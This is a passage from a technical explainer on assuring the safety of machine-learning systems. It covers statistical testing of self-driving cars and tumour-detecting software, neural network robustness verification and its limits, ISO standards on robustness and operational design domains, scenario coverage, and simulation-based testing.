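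An obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47 percent chance of passing this test by covering 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who started out 95 percent sure would need no test miles. Littlewood and Strigini had made the general point in 1993. Someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe it will do so before testing starts.

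Zhao and colleagues, who include Strigini, accept that assessors must justify their priors. They suggest giving the car a simple safety system, such as one that brings it to a safe stop, and building that system without machine learning so that engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Assessors could then use the record of similar verified systems to judge how much confidence is reasonable. Zhao and colleagues also argue that their method adds no hidden optimism to the assessor's stated beliefs, whereas priors chosen for mathematical convenience may add some. But they concede that how to support strong enough beliefs about self-driving cars still "requires investigation".

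That is a good defence of the mathematics, but the simple safety system may be hard to build. A device that stops the car for obstacles has to recognise them, and *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is the complicated part. In snow, a simple monitor that reads laser reflections will either brake for snowflakes or risk missing a motorcycle. The paper proposes having the main system select sensor readings that show the road is clear, so that the monitor only has to check them. Without something like this, a 90 percent belief that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers looks hard to justify.

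### What the calculations take for granted

All these calculations assume that the test resembles live use, and for cars the choice of streets alone can affect the result. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of a self-driving service in San Francisco whose early test areas had a lower baseline crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the service drove more in dense areas, and the baseline for its streets rose to over 30 percent above that average. A clean record from the early period would have made the later service look safer than it was.

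Zhao and colleagues extended their method to cover moving a car from one city to another. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the company wants to make the same claim in another. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no more dangerous in the second city, the car needs no further testing. If she is 99 percent sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if she is 80 percent sure, another 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because her strong belief was about the first city, and it applies to the second only as far as she trusts the comparison between them.

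The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 299 tumour images come from only 30 patients, about ten each, and the software either detects a patient's tumour in every image or misses it in all of them. Then there are only 30 independent trials, and a test with no misses shows only that the sensitivity is at least about 90 percent. Results from miles driven in the same storm or at the same awkward junction can be related in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation in many practical situations, but they left measuring the resulting error to later work.

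Finally, the system has to stay the same. Running a hundred robots for 3.4 years is equivalent to running one for 342 years only if age does not affect the failure rate, so the test provides little evidence of how often a worn part will fail in its tenth year. Software changes too, and a maker who updates a car partway through the test can't simply add the miles driven before the update to those driven after it.

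### A separate test for every group

A low overall failure rate may not show that the software works for every group of patients. Suppose that 3 percent of patients have only one lung, as in the earlier example. A test on 299 patients with tumours would include about nine such patients. Even if the software detects all nine tumours, this shows only that it finds at least 72 percent of tumours in patients with one lung. To show 99 percent for this group, the maker would need to test 299 of these patients with tumours, which would mean recruiting about 10,000 patients with tumours in the ordinary way.

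More tumours are needed when several conditions matter. Four makes of scanner and five age groups give 20 combinations, and 299 tumours for each comes to 5,980. Each of the 20 results still has its own 5 percent risk of being wrong. A simple and cautious way to be 95 percent confident in all of them at once is to divide the 5 percent by 20, which raises the requirement to 597 tumours per combination, or 11,940 in total. To find that many, a screening programme in which 1 percent of people have a tumour would have to scan about 1.2 million people, and more if some combinations were rare.

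Suppose 5 percent of driving takes place at night in the rain, and a regulator wants the 275-million-mile test for those conditions alone. A fleet driving in the usual mix of conditions would have to cover 5.5 billion miles. A company could send its cars out mainly on rainy nights, but they would still have to drive 275 million miles in those conditions. Analysts can reduce these totals by assuming that similar groups or conditions have similar failure rates. That assumption is risky when the test is meant to find out whether one of them has a higher rate.

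### Near misses and other substitutes

Because deaths are so rare, testers look for more common events that might predict them, such as minor crashes, hard braking or a safety driver taking over. Statisticians call these substitutes surrogates. The reasoning depends on a simple product:

rate of harm = rate of surrogate events × average harm per surrogate event

Human drivers have about one death for every 174 reported crashes, according to RAND's figures. If self-driving cars had the same ratio, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough to show that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. Without that assumption, it would take 275 million miles without a death.

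Automated cars may well have a different ratio of deaths to crashes than human drivers. For example, a car that never hits a bollard while parking but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at night would have fewer crashes than a human driver, but a larger share of them would be fatal. The maker can't measure the ratio directly until there have been enough deaths, so it needs other evidence, such as the speeds and angles of the collisions. The ratio must also hold in new places and after software updates, and someone has to record the surrogate events, such as crashes, consistently.

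Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car under test, meet these criteria poorly. Zhao and colleagues accept that many are real near misses worth studying, but warn against using the disengagement rate to measure safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable. Other dangers are never counted because neither the car nor the driver notices them and no accident follows. As the car improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so the rate can fall partly because they miss more dangers. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements also has a reason to reduce the number without making the car safer.

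A falling trend in disengagements is also weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues found statistical forecasts of disengagements useful for planning tests. But one update can make a car more dangerous even if most updates improve it, and the forecast will not reflect the change until new failures occur.

Researchers can sometimes check a surrogate against better data. Scanlon and colleagues give an example from automatic emergency braking. One group of researchers had no mileage figures, so they used the number of times cars were hit from behind as a stand-in for how much people drove them, assuming that the braking system would not affect such crashes. A larger study with mileage data found that cars with the system may be hit from behind slightly less often, which casts doubt on that assumption. The number of times radiologists overrule a scanner's software would need a similar check, because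 it could fall if the software improved or if busy radiologists stopped looking closely.

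## Can robustness be proved mathematically?

A test can only try some of the inputs that a system might meet. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many at once, as long as someone can describe them exactly. For neural networks, researchers mostly try to prove local robustness, which means that the output stays the same for every input within a distance r of a given input. If f is the network and x the given input, the claim is

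f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within r of x

A robust output may still be wrong. Software that reported "no tumour" for every scan, for example, would be perfectly robust. Researchers therefore usually start from test images that the network already classifies correctly.

Robustness is easy to prove for a linear classifier with two inputs. Suppose its score is 3x₁ − 2x₂, and it outputs "tumour" when the score is above zero. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the score is 1. If each input may change by up to r, the worst case lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which reduces the score by 3r + 2r = 5r. The output therefore stays the same if each input changes by less than 1/(3 + 2) = 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the worst-case inputs are 0.8 and 1.2, and the score is zero.

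The safe distance depends on the kinds of change the proof has to cover. If both inputs always move by the same amount b, as two pixels might when the light dims, the score changes by only 3b − 2b = b. Both inputs could then fall by almost 1 without flipping the answer.

### From one formula to a network

A neural network consists of many such sums arranged in layers. Between layers, most networks apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Because ReLU's graph bends sharply at zero, no single formula gives the worst case.

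A verifier is a program that looks for a proof of robustness. One method is to calculate the lowest and highest values each unit in a layer can take, then use these bounds to do the same for the next layer. For example, a network might have two units, where the first computes x₁ + x₂, the second computes x₁, and the output is the first minus the second minus 0.5. Both inputs start at 1 and may change by up to 0.2. The first unit must then lie between 1.6 and 2.4, and the second between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest output these bounds allow is 1.6 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the verifier can't rule out a change of sign. But the output can't reach −0.1, because x₁ would have to be 0.8 in the first unit and 1.2 in the second. The true minimum is 0.3.

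Splitting the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound, solves this. If x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1, the bounds give a minimum of 1.6 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.1. If it lies between 1 and 1.2, they give 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.5, which is also 0.1. Both minimums are above zero, so the proof is complete.

Better verifiers also track how units depend on each other and would settle this example without splitting, but in larger networks they still have to split on ReLU units whose input could be positive or negative. Twenty such units have about a million combinations, and fifty have about a million billion. Good verifiers can skip most of these combinations, but not always. A 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, a specification on checking AI systems, classifies the problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large network.

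Verifiers also search for counterexamples by making small changes to the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest. One altered image that changes the network's answer disproves robustness, and anyone can check it by running the network. Failing to find such an image does not prove robustness. A verifier can therefore end with a proof, a counterexample or no result, which happens when its bounds are too loose or it runs out of time.

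### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

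A developer shouldn't expect to settle 94 percent of questions about a product. The questions were meant to compare tools, and some proposers had filtered out the easy ones. Many of the networks were also tiny. The vision transformers, for example, had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

One set of questions was about image classifiers that a researcher had trained to be provably robust. The table gives results for three of these networks. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

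| Images | Largest change to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Right on unchanged images | Right and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

People would hardly notice a change of 2 on this scale. Networks trained without regard to proofs get well over 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images right, so making robustness provable currently means losing a lot of accuracy. It also takes a lot of computing. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 percent of images across six such networks, and on 14 percent for the worst one.

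Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool. For most questions nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to write out their proofs of robustness so that a separate program could check them.

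Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. If an input is very close to the boundary between two answers, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network a hospital runs. The organisers had to fix the software versions to decide whether borderline counterexamples were valid.

### Guarantees from random noise

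Randomised smoothing works without analysing the network's internals. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If the input changes slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one, so an answer that had a large majority must still have a majority.

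Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would get the most common answer. The smoothed answer then can't change within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ again turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then R is 0.58. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this covers a change of about 0.01 in all of them at once, or 0.58 in just one.

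The guarantee is probabilistic because the developer has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9 percent confident, by the reasoning used earlier for failure-free tests, that p is at least 0.993, which gives an R of about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, R rises to about 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing extends the safe distance by only about half.

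Smoothing works on networks far too large for an ordinary verifier, because it only requires running them. But the noise can hide important details, such as a very small tumour, and thousands of runs per scan take time. A hospital that saved time by running the original network once would lose the guarantee, which applies only to the smoothed classifier.

### Do live inputs lie near the tested ones?

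A proof about small changes to a known image is useful only if live images fall within the range it covers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023) states that a local guarantee for one test sample does not extend to the others.

Hardly any live photograph is likely to be close enough. It will show a different patient or street, and even two photographs of exactly the same scene may differ too much. Suppose each colour value has a 99.9 percent chance of differing by no more than 2 between those two photographs. If the values vary independently, the chance that all 3,072 stay within that limit is 0.999^3072, or about 5 percent. If the chance for each value is 95 percent, the chance for the whole picture is less than one in 10^68.

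The competition included networks trained to recognise German road signs. The most accurate was right on 96.5 percent of German test signs, but on only 88.2 percent of Belgian signs and 81.5 percent of Chinese signs from the classes shared with the German data. The verification questions were about small pixel changes to three German signs per network. Even if a verifier had proved robustness in every case, a buyer in Belgium could not have learned from the proofs that accuracy was lower there.

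A developer could instead run the verifier on each live input, as smoothing already does. A proof would then show that slight noise or tampering had not decided the answer for this patient. The answer could still be wrong, because a network can consistently rely on a shortcut. For example, a classifier that takes snow as evidence of a bear may well keep answering "bear" when the pixels change slightly.

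If a verifier can prove robustness for 66 percent of randomly chosen test images, it can probably also do so for about 66 percent of new images from the same source. Like an ordinary accuracy score, this estimate may not hold for a hospital whose scans come from another source.

### Systems with a few bounded inputs

The objection is much weaker when a system has few inputs and each has known limits. Developers can then try to prove global robustness, which covers every possible input instead of only those close to a few samples. ISO/IEC gives the example of collision avoidance for aircraft, where the inputs have a clear physical meaning.

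The competition used 45 small networks of this kind, from a system called ACAS Xu. Each has 300 neurons and takes five inputs, which describe the relative positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. It then advises whether and how to turn. A typical question is whether a network meets a requirement across a whole range of situations. For instance, it must never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

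Three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of under two minutes for each. In the original research, some checks took days and others never finished. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. SobolBox, which looks for violations by sampling and optimisation, found counterexamples in 42 of those 47 cases, but this kind of testing could not show that there were no more violations.

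Even these proofs assume the inputs are correct. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give correct advice for a situation that does not exist. Sensible advice at each moment also does not guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other. To prove that they will, engineers also need a model of how the aircraft move and how the pilots respond, and the proof applies to real flights only to the extent that the model is accurate.

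### Proofs about realistic changes

A camera image has too many inputs for a proof over every possible picture, but a few numbers can describe many realistic changes. A change in overall brightness needs only one number, as in the two-input example. ISO/IEC describes proving that a system still classifies a picture of a car as a "car" after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Rotation can turn a pixel at the edge of the car from black to white, so a proof that only allows each colour value to change by up to 2 would not cover it.

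One set in the 2026 competition applied this idea to a camera moving indoors, as it would on a robot. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples to six. But the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, and a robot's camera would probably shake far more.

Researchers can also use a second network to generate the changes. In another set, a generator produced slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for eight. A third set tested a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A generator replaced the camera, which left four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. For 59 of 60 cases, tools proved that the steering network's output stayed within a margin of a simple formula's result.

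The taxiing proofs cover whole ranges of positions and headings, so they do not depend on how close a live photograph is to a stored one. But they cover only conditions that the image generator can reproduce. If it cannot produce images of a wet taxiway at dusk, the proof omits that case, and someone has to compare generated images with real ones to discover the gap.

### Blur, fog and noise

Developers who cannot prove that a system is robust to fog can still test its performance in fog. In a corruption test, they take images with known answers, add a disturbance such as blur, fog or noise at several strengths, and measure how far accuracy falls. ImageNet-C, a widely used corruption test, applies 15 corruptions at five strengths each, so 1,000 photographs yield 75,000 test images.

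These changes are much larger than those covered by most proofs, and the test works on networks of any size. It also shows how quickly accuracy drops as conditions get worse, which could help a maker decide when a camera system should stop operating.

But the test covers only a sample of conditions. A network that copes with five strengths of artificial fog may still fail in real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. A simple filter applied evenly across the picture doesn't reproduce this effect. A model trained on web images may also score highly only because its training images included these particular corruptions.

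### What the robustness standards require

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers all these approaches. Part 1, a technical report that ISO/IEC published in March 2021, gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2, an international standard since August 2023, deals with formal methods, meaning mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification. It describes four properties that a developer might try to prove:

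- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs vary. Local robustness is an example.
- Sensitivity is how much the output varies, which matters most for networks that estimate a quantity.
- Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output most. For a network that recognises vehicles, a developer might check that the wheels count for more than the background.
- Reachability concerns what can happen over many steps, such as whether an aircraft that follows the network's advice could end up in a collision.

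A relevance check could expose the kind of shortcut that a stability proof misses. But it is the check most open to argument, since experts may disagree about which inputs should matter. Part 2 suggests agreeing in advance how to settle such disputes, for instance by a vote.

For stability, Part 2 requires developers to state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect to hold. It leaves them to decide how large the range should be and how many test images need a proof.

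ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025) covers statistical methods, including corruption tests. National bodies finished voting on it in spring 2026, and ISO still listed it as under development in June. The draft requires an organisation to describe where it intends to use the system and which disturbances it expects there, then test the disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. To address the rounding problem, it recommends, but does not require, checking whether moving the network to different hardware affects robustness.

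The closely related ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 covers formal methods, simulation and other kinds of evaluation. ISO sent the first final draft back to the committee in October 2025. A second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026), entered the formal approval stage in February 2026. The 2025 draft explains the trade-off between methods that scale well and methods that give exact answers, but does not prescribe one approach for all systems.

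None of the four documents sets a pass mark. The draft of Part 3 comes closest, because it requires the organisation to choose a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. In a corruption test, the system counts as robust if its performance falls by less than that threshold. Choosing the number in advance stops a maker from adjusting it to fit the results, but the maker can still choose a lenient one.

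A limit on the drop in accuracy also needs a separate requirement for accuracy itself. Suppose the maker of the imagined scanner allows a drop of three percentage points when images are blurred. Software that falls from 95 to 90 percent accuracy would fail, while less accurate software that falls from 60 to 58 percent would pass.

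## Can live operating conditions be listed and rehearsed in advance?

Testing a system under the conditions in which it will be used first requires a list of those conditions. For a self-driving car, that list is the operational design domain (ODD), a written description of the conditions in which the car is designed to drive. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, sets out how to write one. The standard is mainly for level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over on request, and level 4 systems, which can bring the car to safety by themselves.

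### Writing the list

ISO 34503 divides an ODD into three branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as lanes, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include the weather, the light and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the car itself. Each branch splits into attributes, and whoever writes the ODD must give each attribute an objective measure, such as "less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour" for light rain.

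The table shows part of an ODD for an imaginary shuttle bus. The rain and speed limits come from examples in the standard.

| Branch | Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | One mapped district, except the port |
| Scenery | Road type | Local and distributor roads |
| Environmental conditions | Rainfall | Less than 2.5 mm an hour |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain |

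A maker who writes only "rain" in an ODD has included heavy rain, because a broad attribute includes everything under it. Likewise, a zone includes everything inside it unless the maker excludes something. A vague ODD therefore covers many conditions, and the maker has to support the claim for all of them.

PAS 1883, an earlier document from the British standards body (BSI), influenced ISO 34503. BSI's new edition, *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), revises it into a guide to applying the ISO standard, with more examples and more detail on the grammar of ODD statements. It also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

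ISO 34503 leaves it to the manufacturer to set each limit. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) suggests working backwards from accidents. For a self-parking car, the method starts with a collision with a pedestrian and traces its possible causes. One cause is a failure to detect the pedestrian, which can depend on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the angle of the sun and the car's speed, so all of these become attributes. The method then uses simulated drives to adjust the limits automatically. A person still needs to check the results, because for some drives above 56.64 km/h, one published rule puts the car inside its ODD and another puts it outside.

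No list of operating conditions will be complete. ISO 34503 states that in practice an ODD can't cover everything that may occur where the car drives. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open context" for surroundings that nobody can fully specify at design time because they are too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. For instance, a limit on rainfall would not exclude a flooded road, because water can remain after the rain stops. Flooded roads were the hazard behind a recall of Waymo's cars.

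### Ten million combinations

Even a short list gives a huge number of combinations. Ten attributes with five values each give

5^10 = 9,765,625

At one simulated minute per combination, running them all would take one computer more than 18 years, or a thousand computers a week. But one successful run per combination proves little. Showing a 99 percent success rate in each would take 299 runs without a failure, for a total of 2.9 billion runs.

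Testers can instead make sure every pair of values occurs in at least one test. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. These tests would expose a failure that happens whenever it rains in the dark, but they could miss one that also requires a cyclist.

Coverage is the share of listed items that the tests include. ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the operational design domain (ODD) to analyse coverage. ISO 34505 (*Road vehicles*, 2025) adds ways to evaluate test cases, for example by how common, critical or complex a scenario is.

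*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) applies coverage measures to more than 200,000 scenarios taken from recordings of motorway traffic. The measures check whether the scenarios cover the relevant parts of the ODD and everything relevant in the recordings. The researchers could reach 100 percent coverage under certain conditions, but they left the completeness of the recordings to future work. A danger missing from both the recordings and the list of relevant ODD parts can't lower either score.

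Coverage scores also don't show how little evidence there is for rare situations. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) reports on 1,104 hours of simulated driving, divided into 113,767 segments. One way of sorting them produced 175 scenario classes, 15 of which contained three-quarters of the segments. The other 160 averaged about 180 segments each. A simple coverage score counts a class as covered after one segment, but even 180 segments without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.7 percent.

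### Known and unknown dangers

The ISO 26262 series, the main set of standards on the safety of car electronics, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a camera that misses a pedestrian because of low sun may have no fault. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) (ISO, 2022), covers risks like this, which arise because a system's specification leaves something out or its performance is not good enough.

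ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously. The examples here are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops behind a queue, as it did in tests | Low sun hides a red light from the camera |
| Unknown | A carnival float that the car would avoid | A mirrored lorry that the car would mistake for open road |

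Engineers can deal with a known hazard by improving the system, restricting its use or handing control to a driver. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, long test drives and varied simulations. If they discover that the car can't detect mirrored lorries, they can start working on that hazard. They aim to leave as few hazards unknown as possible.

It is hard to know when that group is small enough. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how likely they are. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. Techniques based on recordings or optimisation focused on moving objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians,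 although the ODD also includes roads and weather.

An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example of how to turn an acceptable rate of harm into a testing target. In words, its formula is

acceptable rate of harm = rate of dangerous behaviour × chance of being in a situation where it could cause harm × chance that nobody can prevent the harm × chance that the harm is severe

Suppose a maker accepts one severe injury in 100 million hours and estimates each of the three chances at one in ten. The maker can then accept dangerous behaviour once in 100,000 hours. Showing that the car meets this limit takes about 300,000 hours without dangerous behaviour, instead of 300 million hours without a severe injury.

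*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises this shortcut because the formula does not add up the risks from different kinds of dangerous behaviour. The chances may also depend on the car's own decisions, such as how closely it follows other vehicles. Each chance therefore needs its own evidence, which reduces the saving.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

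Engineers can estimate how much they are missing from how often they still find something new. The simplest method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next situation is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of situations seen

If engineers sort 10,000 stretches of driving into kinds, and 100 kinds appear only once, the next stretch has about a 1 percent chance of being a kind they haven't seen before.

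*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses a different method, based on how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon in a set. The researchers add an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to the known ones, then draw scenarios at random until every category has come up. This gives the number of scenarios a company must record to be confident that it has seen every category above that frequency. For 95 percent confidence, the company needs about 9,900 scenarios if there are a thousand equally common categories, and about 17 million if there are a million.

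This method gives no assurance about rarer categories, which can add up. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation that each occur once in a million stretches of driving. Together they make up 1 percent of all driving, but a company that records 10,000 stretches will probably miss any particular kind. The Good–Turing estimate would be close to the 1 percent total, because about 100 of the rare kinds would have appeared once, but it can't identify the kinds that haven't appeared. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the events that trigger dangerous behaviour are spread across many rare kinds like this, finding enough of them before release may be too expensive.

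A third method is to plot coverage as recordings accumulate and extend the curve. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) applies this to 13,599 pairs of speeds, one pair for each road user entering and leaving the recorded area. A standard curve, the Weibull distribution, fitted the growth in coverage well. But when each recording covered a large part of the total, the curve overestimated how complete the data were.

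All three methods depend on how people define a new kind of situation. A company that treats all rain as one category will seem to have a complete list sooner than one that divides rain into five. The recordings must also resemble live use, since a summer of driving can't show how many kinds of winter hazard remain to be found. Even a good estimate measures only how often new situations occur, and most of them may be harmless.

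### Deriving the conditions from data

Engineers can also derive an ODD from recordings instead of writing it by hand. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded situation as a point with one coordinate per measurement, such as height or speed. They place a bell-shaped bump on every point, with a height of 1 at the centre that falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps are wider where the recordings are close together. The score for a new situation x is

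α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

where α₁(x) is the height of the first bump at x, and so on. If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 there, and the rest are too far away to matter, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

A situation counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using recordings they had held back, so that no more than about 10 percent of similar situations would wrongly fall outside. If engineers have examples that must stay outside, the method shrinks the bumps that contribute most to those examples' scores until every score is below a chosen limit.

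Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two early versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They knew the correct ODD for both, so they could check the method's results on a million test points. More than 99 percent of the points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But it included only 59 percent of the points that belonged in the ODD for the vertical system and 46 percent for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD. The 10 percent limit on wrong exclusions did not prevent this, since it applies only to situations like the recorded ones.

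The method did much better than a convex hull, the shape a stretched rubber band would make around the data. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's ODD. The hull wrongly accepted 55 percent of points in that region. The new method wrongly accepted 4 percent, and less than 1 percent after the researchers gave it examples from the region.

A derived ODD shows where a system has often operated, which may not be where it is safe. If cars in the recordings regularly took a bend too fast, that speed would be inside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this. They did not test what happens when live conditions differ from the recorded ones. They recommend their method as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

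### Checking the conditions during use

The limits of an ODD protect people only if the car can predict that it will cross them early enough to respond. Under ISO 34503, the car or a human dispatcher must be able to compare current conditions with the ODD. If the car is about to leave its ODD, it should ask a person to take over, switch to a more limited mode or bring itself to a safe state, such as a stop. The standard describes this process but does not set detailed requirements for the monitoring. Speed and location are easy to check, but fog may make visibility hard to measure because it also affects the car's sensors.

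A network can also meet unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), explains this using road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear too seldom in the training data for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign because the training settings that gave the best overall score worked badly for that sign. Checking the weather and the type of road would not reveal either problem.

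Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs that the network was not trained to handle. Some detectors check for low confidence in the network's answer, and others measure how far an input is from the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe uses throughout a system's life, such as helping developers find gaps in their data before release and triggering a fallback during use.

False alarms are a serious limitation. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, one in 10,000 of them is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar pictures and 1 percent of ordinary ones. In an hour, it would flag three or four unfamiliar pictures and 360 ordinary ones. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but at 70 km/h it would travel almost 20 metres for every second it waited.

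The network can also be right about an unfamiliar picture and confidently wrong about a familiar one. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance therefore combine the network's uncertainty with measurements of weather and light to estimate how likely the obstacle detector is to be right at that moment.

Engineers also need evidence that the detector works, but they can't test it on situations they have not imagined. Christensen and colleagues left learned detectors out of their comparison partly because each would need its own training, safety evidence and ODD.

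### Rehearsing in simulation

Makers test many scenarios in simulation because staging them on real roads would be slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. They often start from a scenario with ranges instead of exact values. In an example from Birkemeyer and colleagues, a car drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. Testers then choose exact speeds for each run, such as 45 and 4 km/h. In an open-loop test, the simulator feeds the system fixed data regardless of its decisions. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions affect what happens next, so braking changes the distance to the pedestrian.

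Testers can take the values from recorded traffic, choose them at random or have a computer search for the worst ones. A search finds failures quickly but doesn't show how often they would happen on the road. Testers can estimate that without millions of uneventful runs by using importance sampling, which makes rare events more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for the change.

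Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one drive in 10,000, and the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. If the car never crashes otherwise, it has one crash in a million drives, so testers would need about 10 million ordinary runs to see ten crashes. They could instead put such a pedestrian in half of the runs and see about ten crashes in only 2,000. Each crash then gets a weight equal to the event's real frequency divided by its frequency in the simulation:

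0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

The estimated crash rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, which is again one in a million.

The weight is only as accurate as the estimate of the real frequency. If pedestrians actually step out on one drive in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the calculated rate, and more simulation would not reveal the error. The method also can't correct for events that the simulator never produces.

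The simulated crashes must also match what would happen on the road. To check this, engineers can run a test on a track, reproduce it in the simulator with the same speeds and positions, and compare results such as stopping distance. They need to repeat the track test because real results vary. If ten real stops take between 14 and 16 metres, a simulated stop of 15.5 metres is consistent with them, but one of 12 metres is not.

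A simulator can produce the same number of failures as track tests without reproducing the same failures. Suppose a car avoids a dummy pedestrian in 90 of 100 track tests and in 90 of the 100 simulated copies. If the ten simulated failures occur in different tests from the ten real ones, the simulator has missed every real failure. Engineers therefore need to compare the results test by test. For cameras, they can also run the network on real and simulated images of the same scene and compare its mistakes, because an image that looks realistic to people may lack the glare that confuses the network. These comparisons are hardest for severe crashes, which engineers can't safely reproduce with real traffic.

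### Qualifying the simulator

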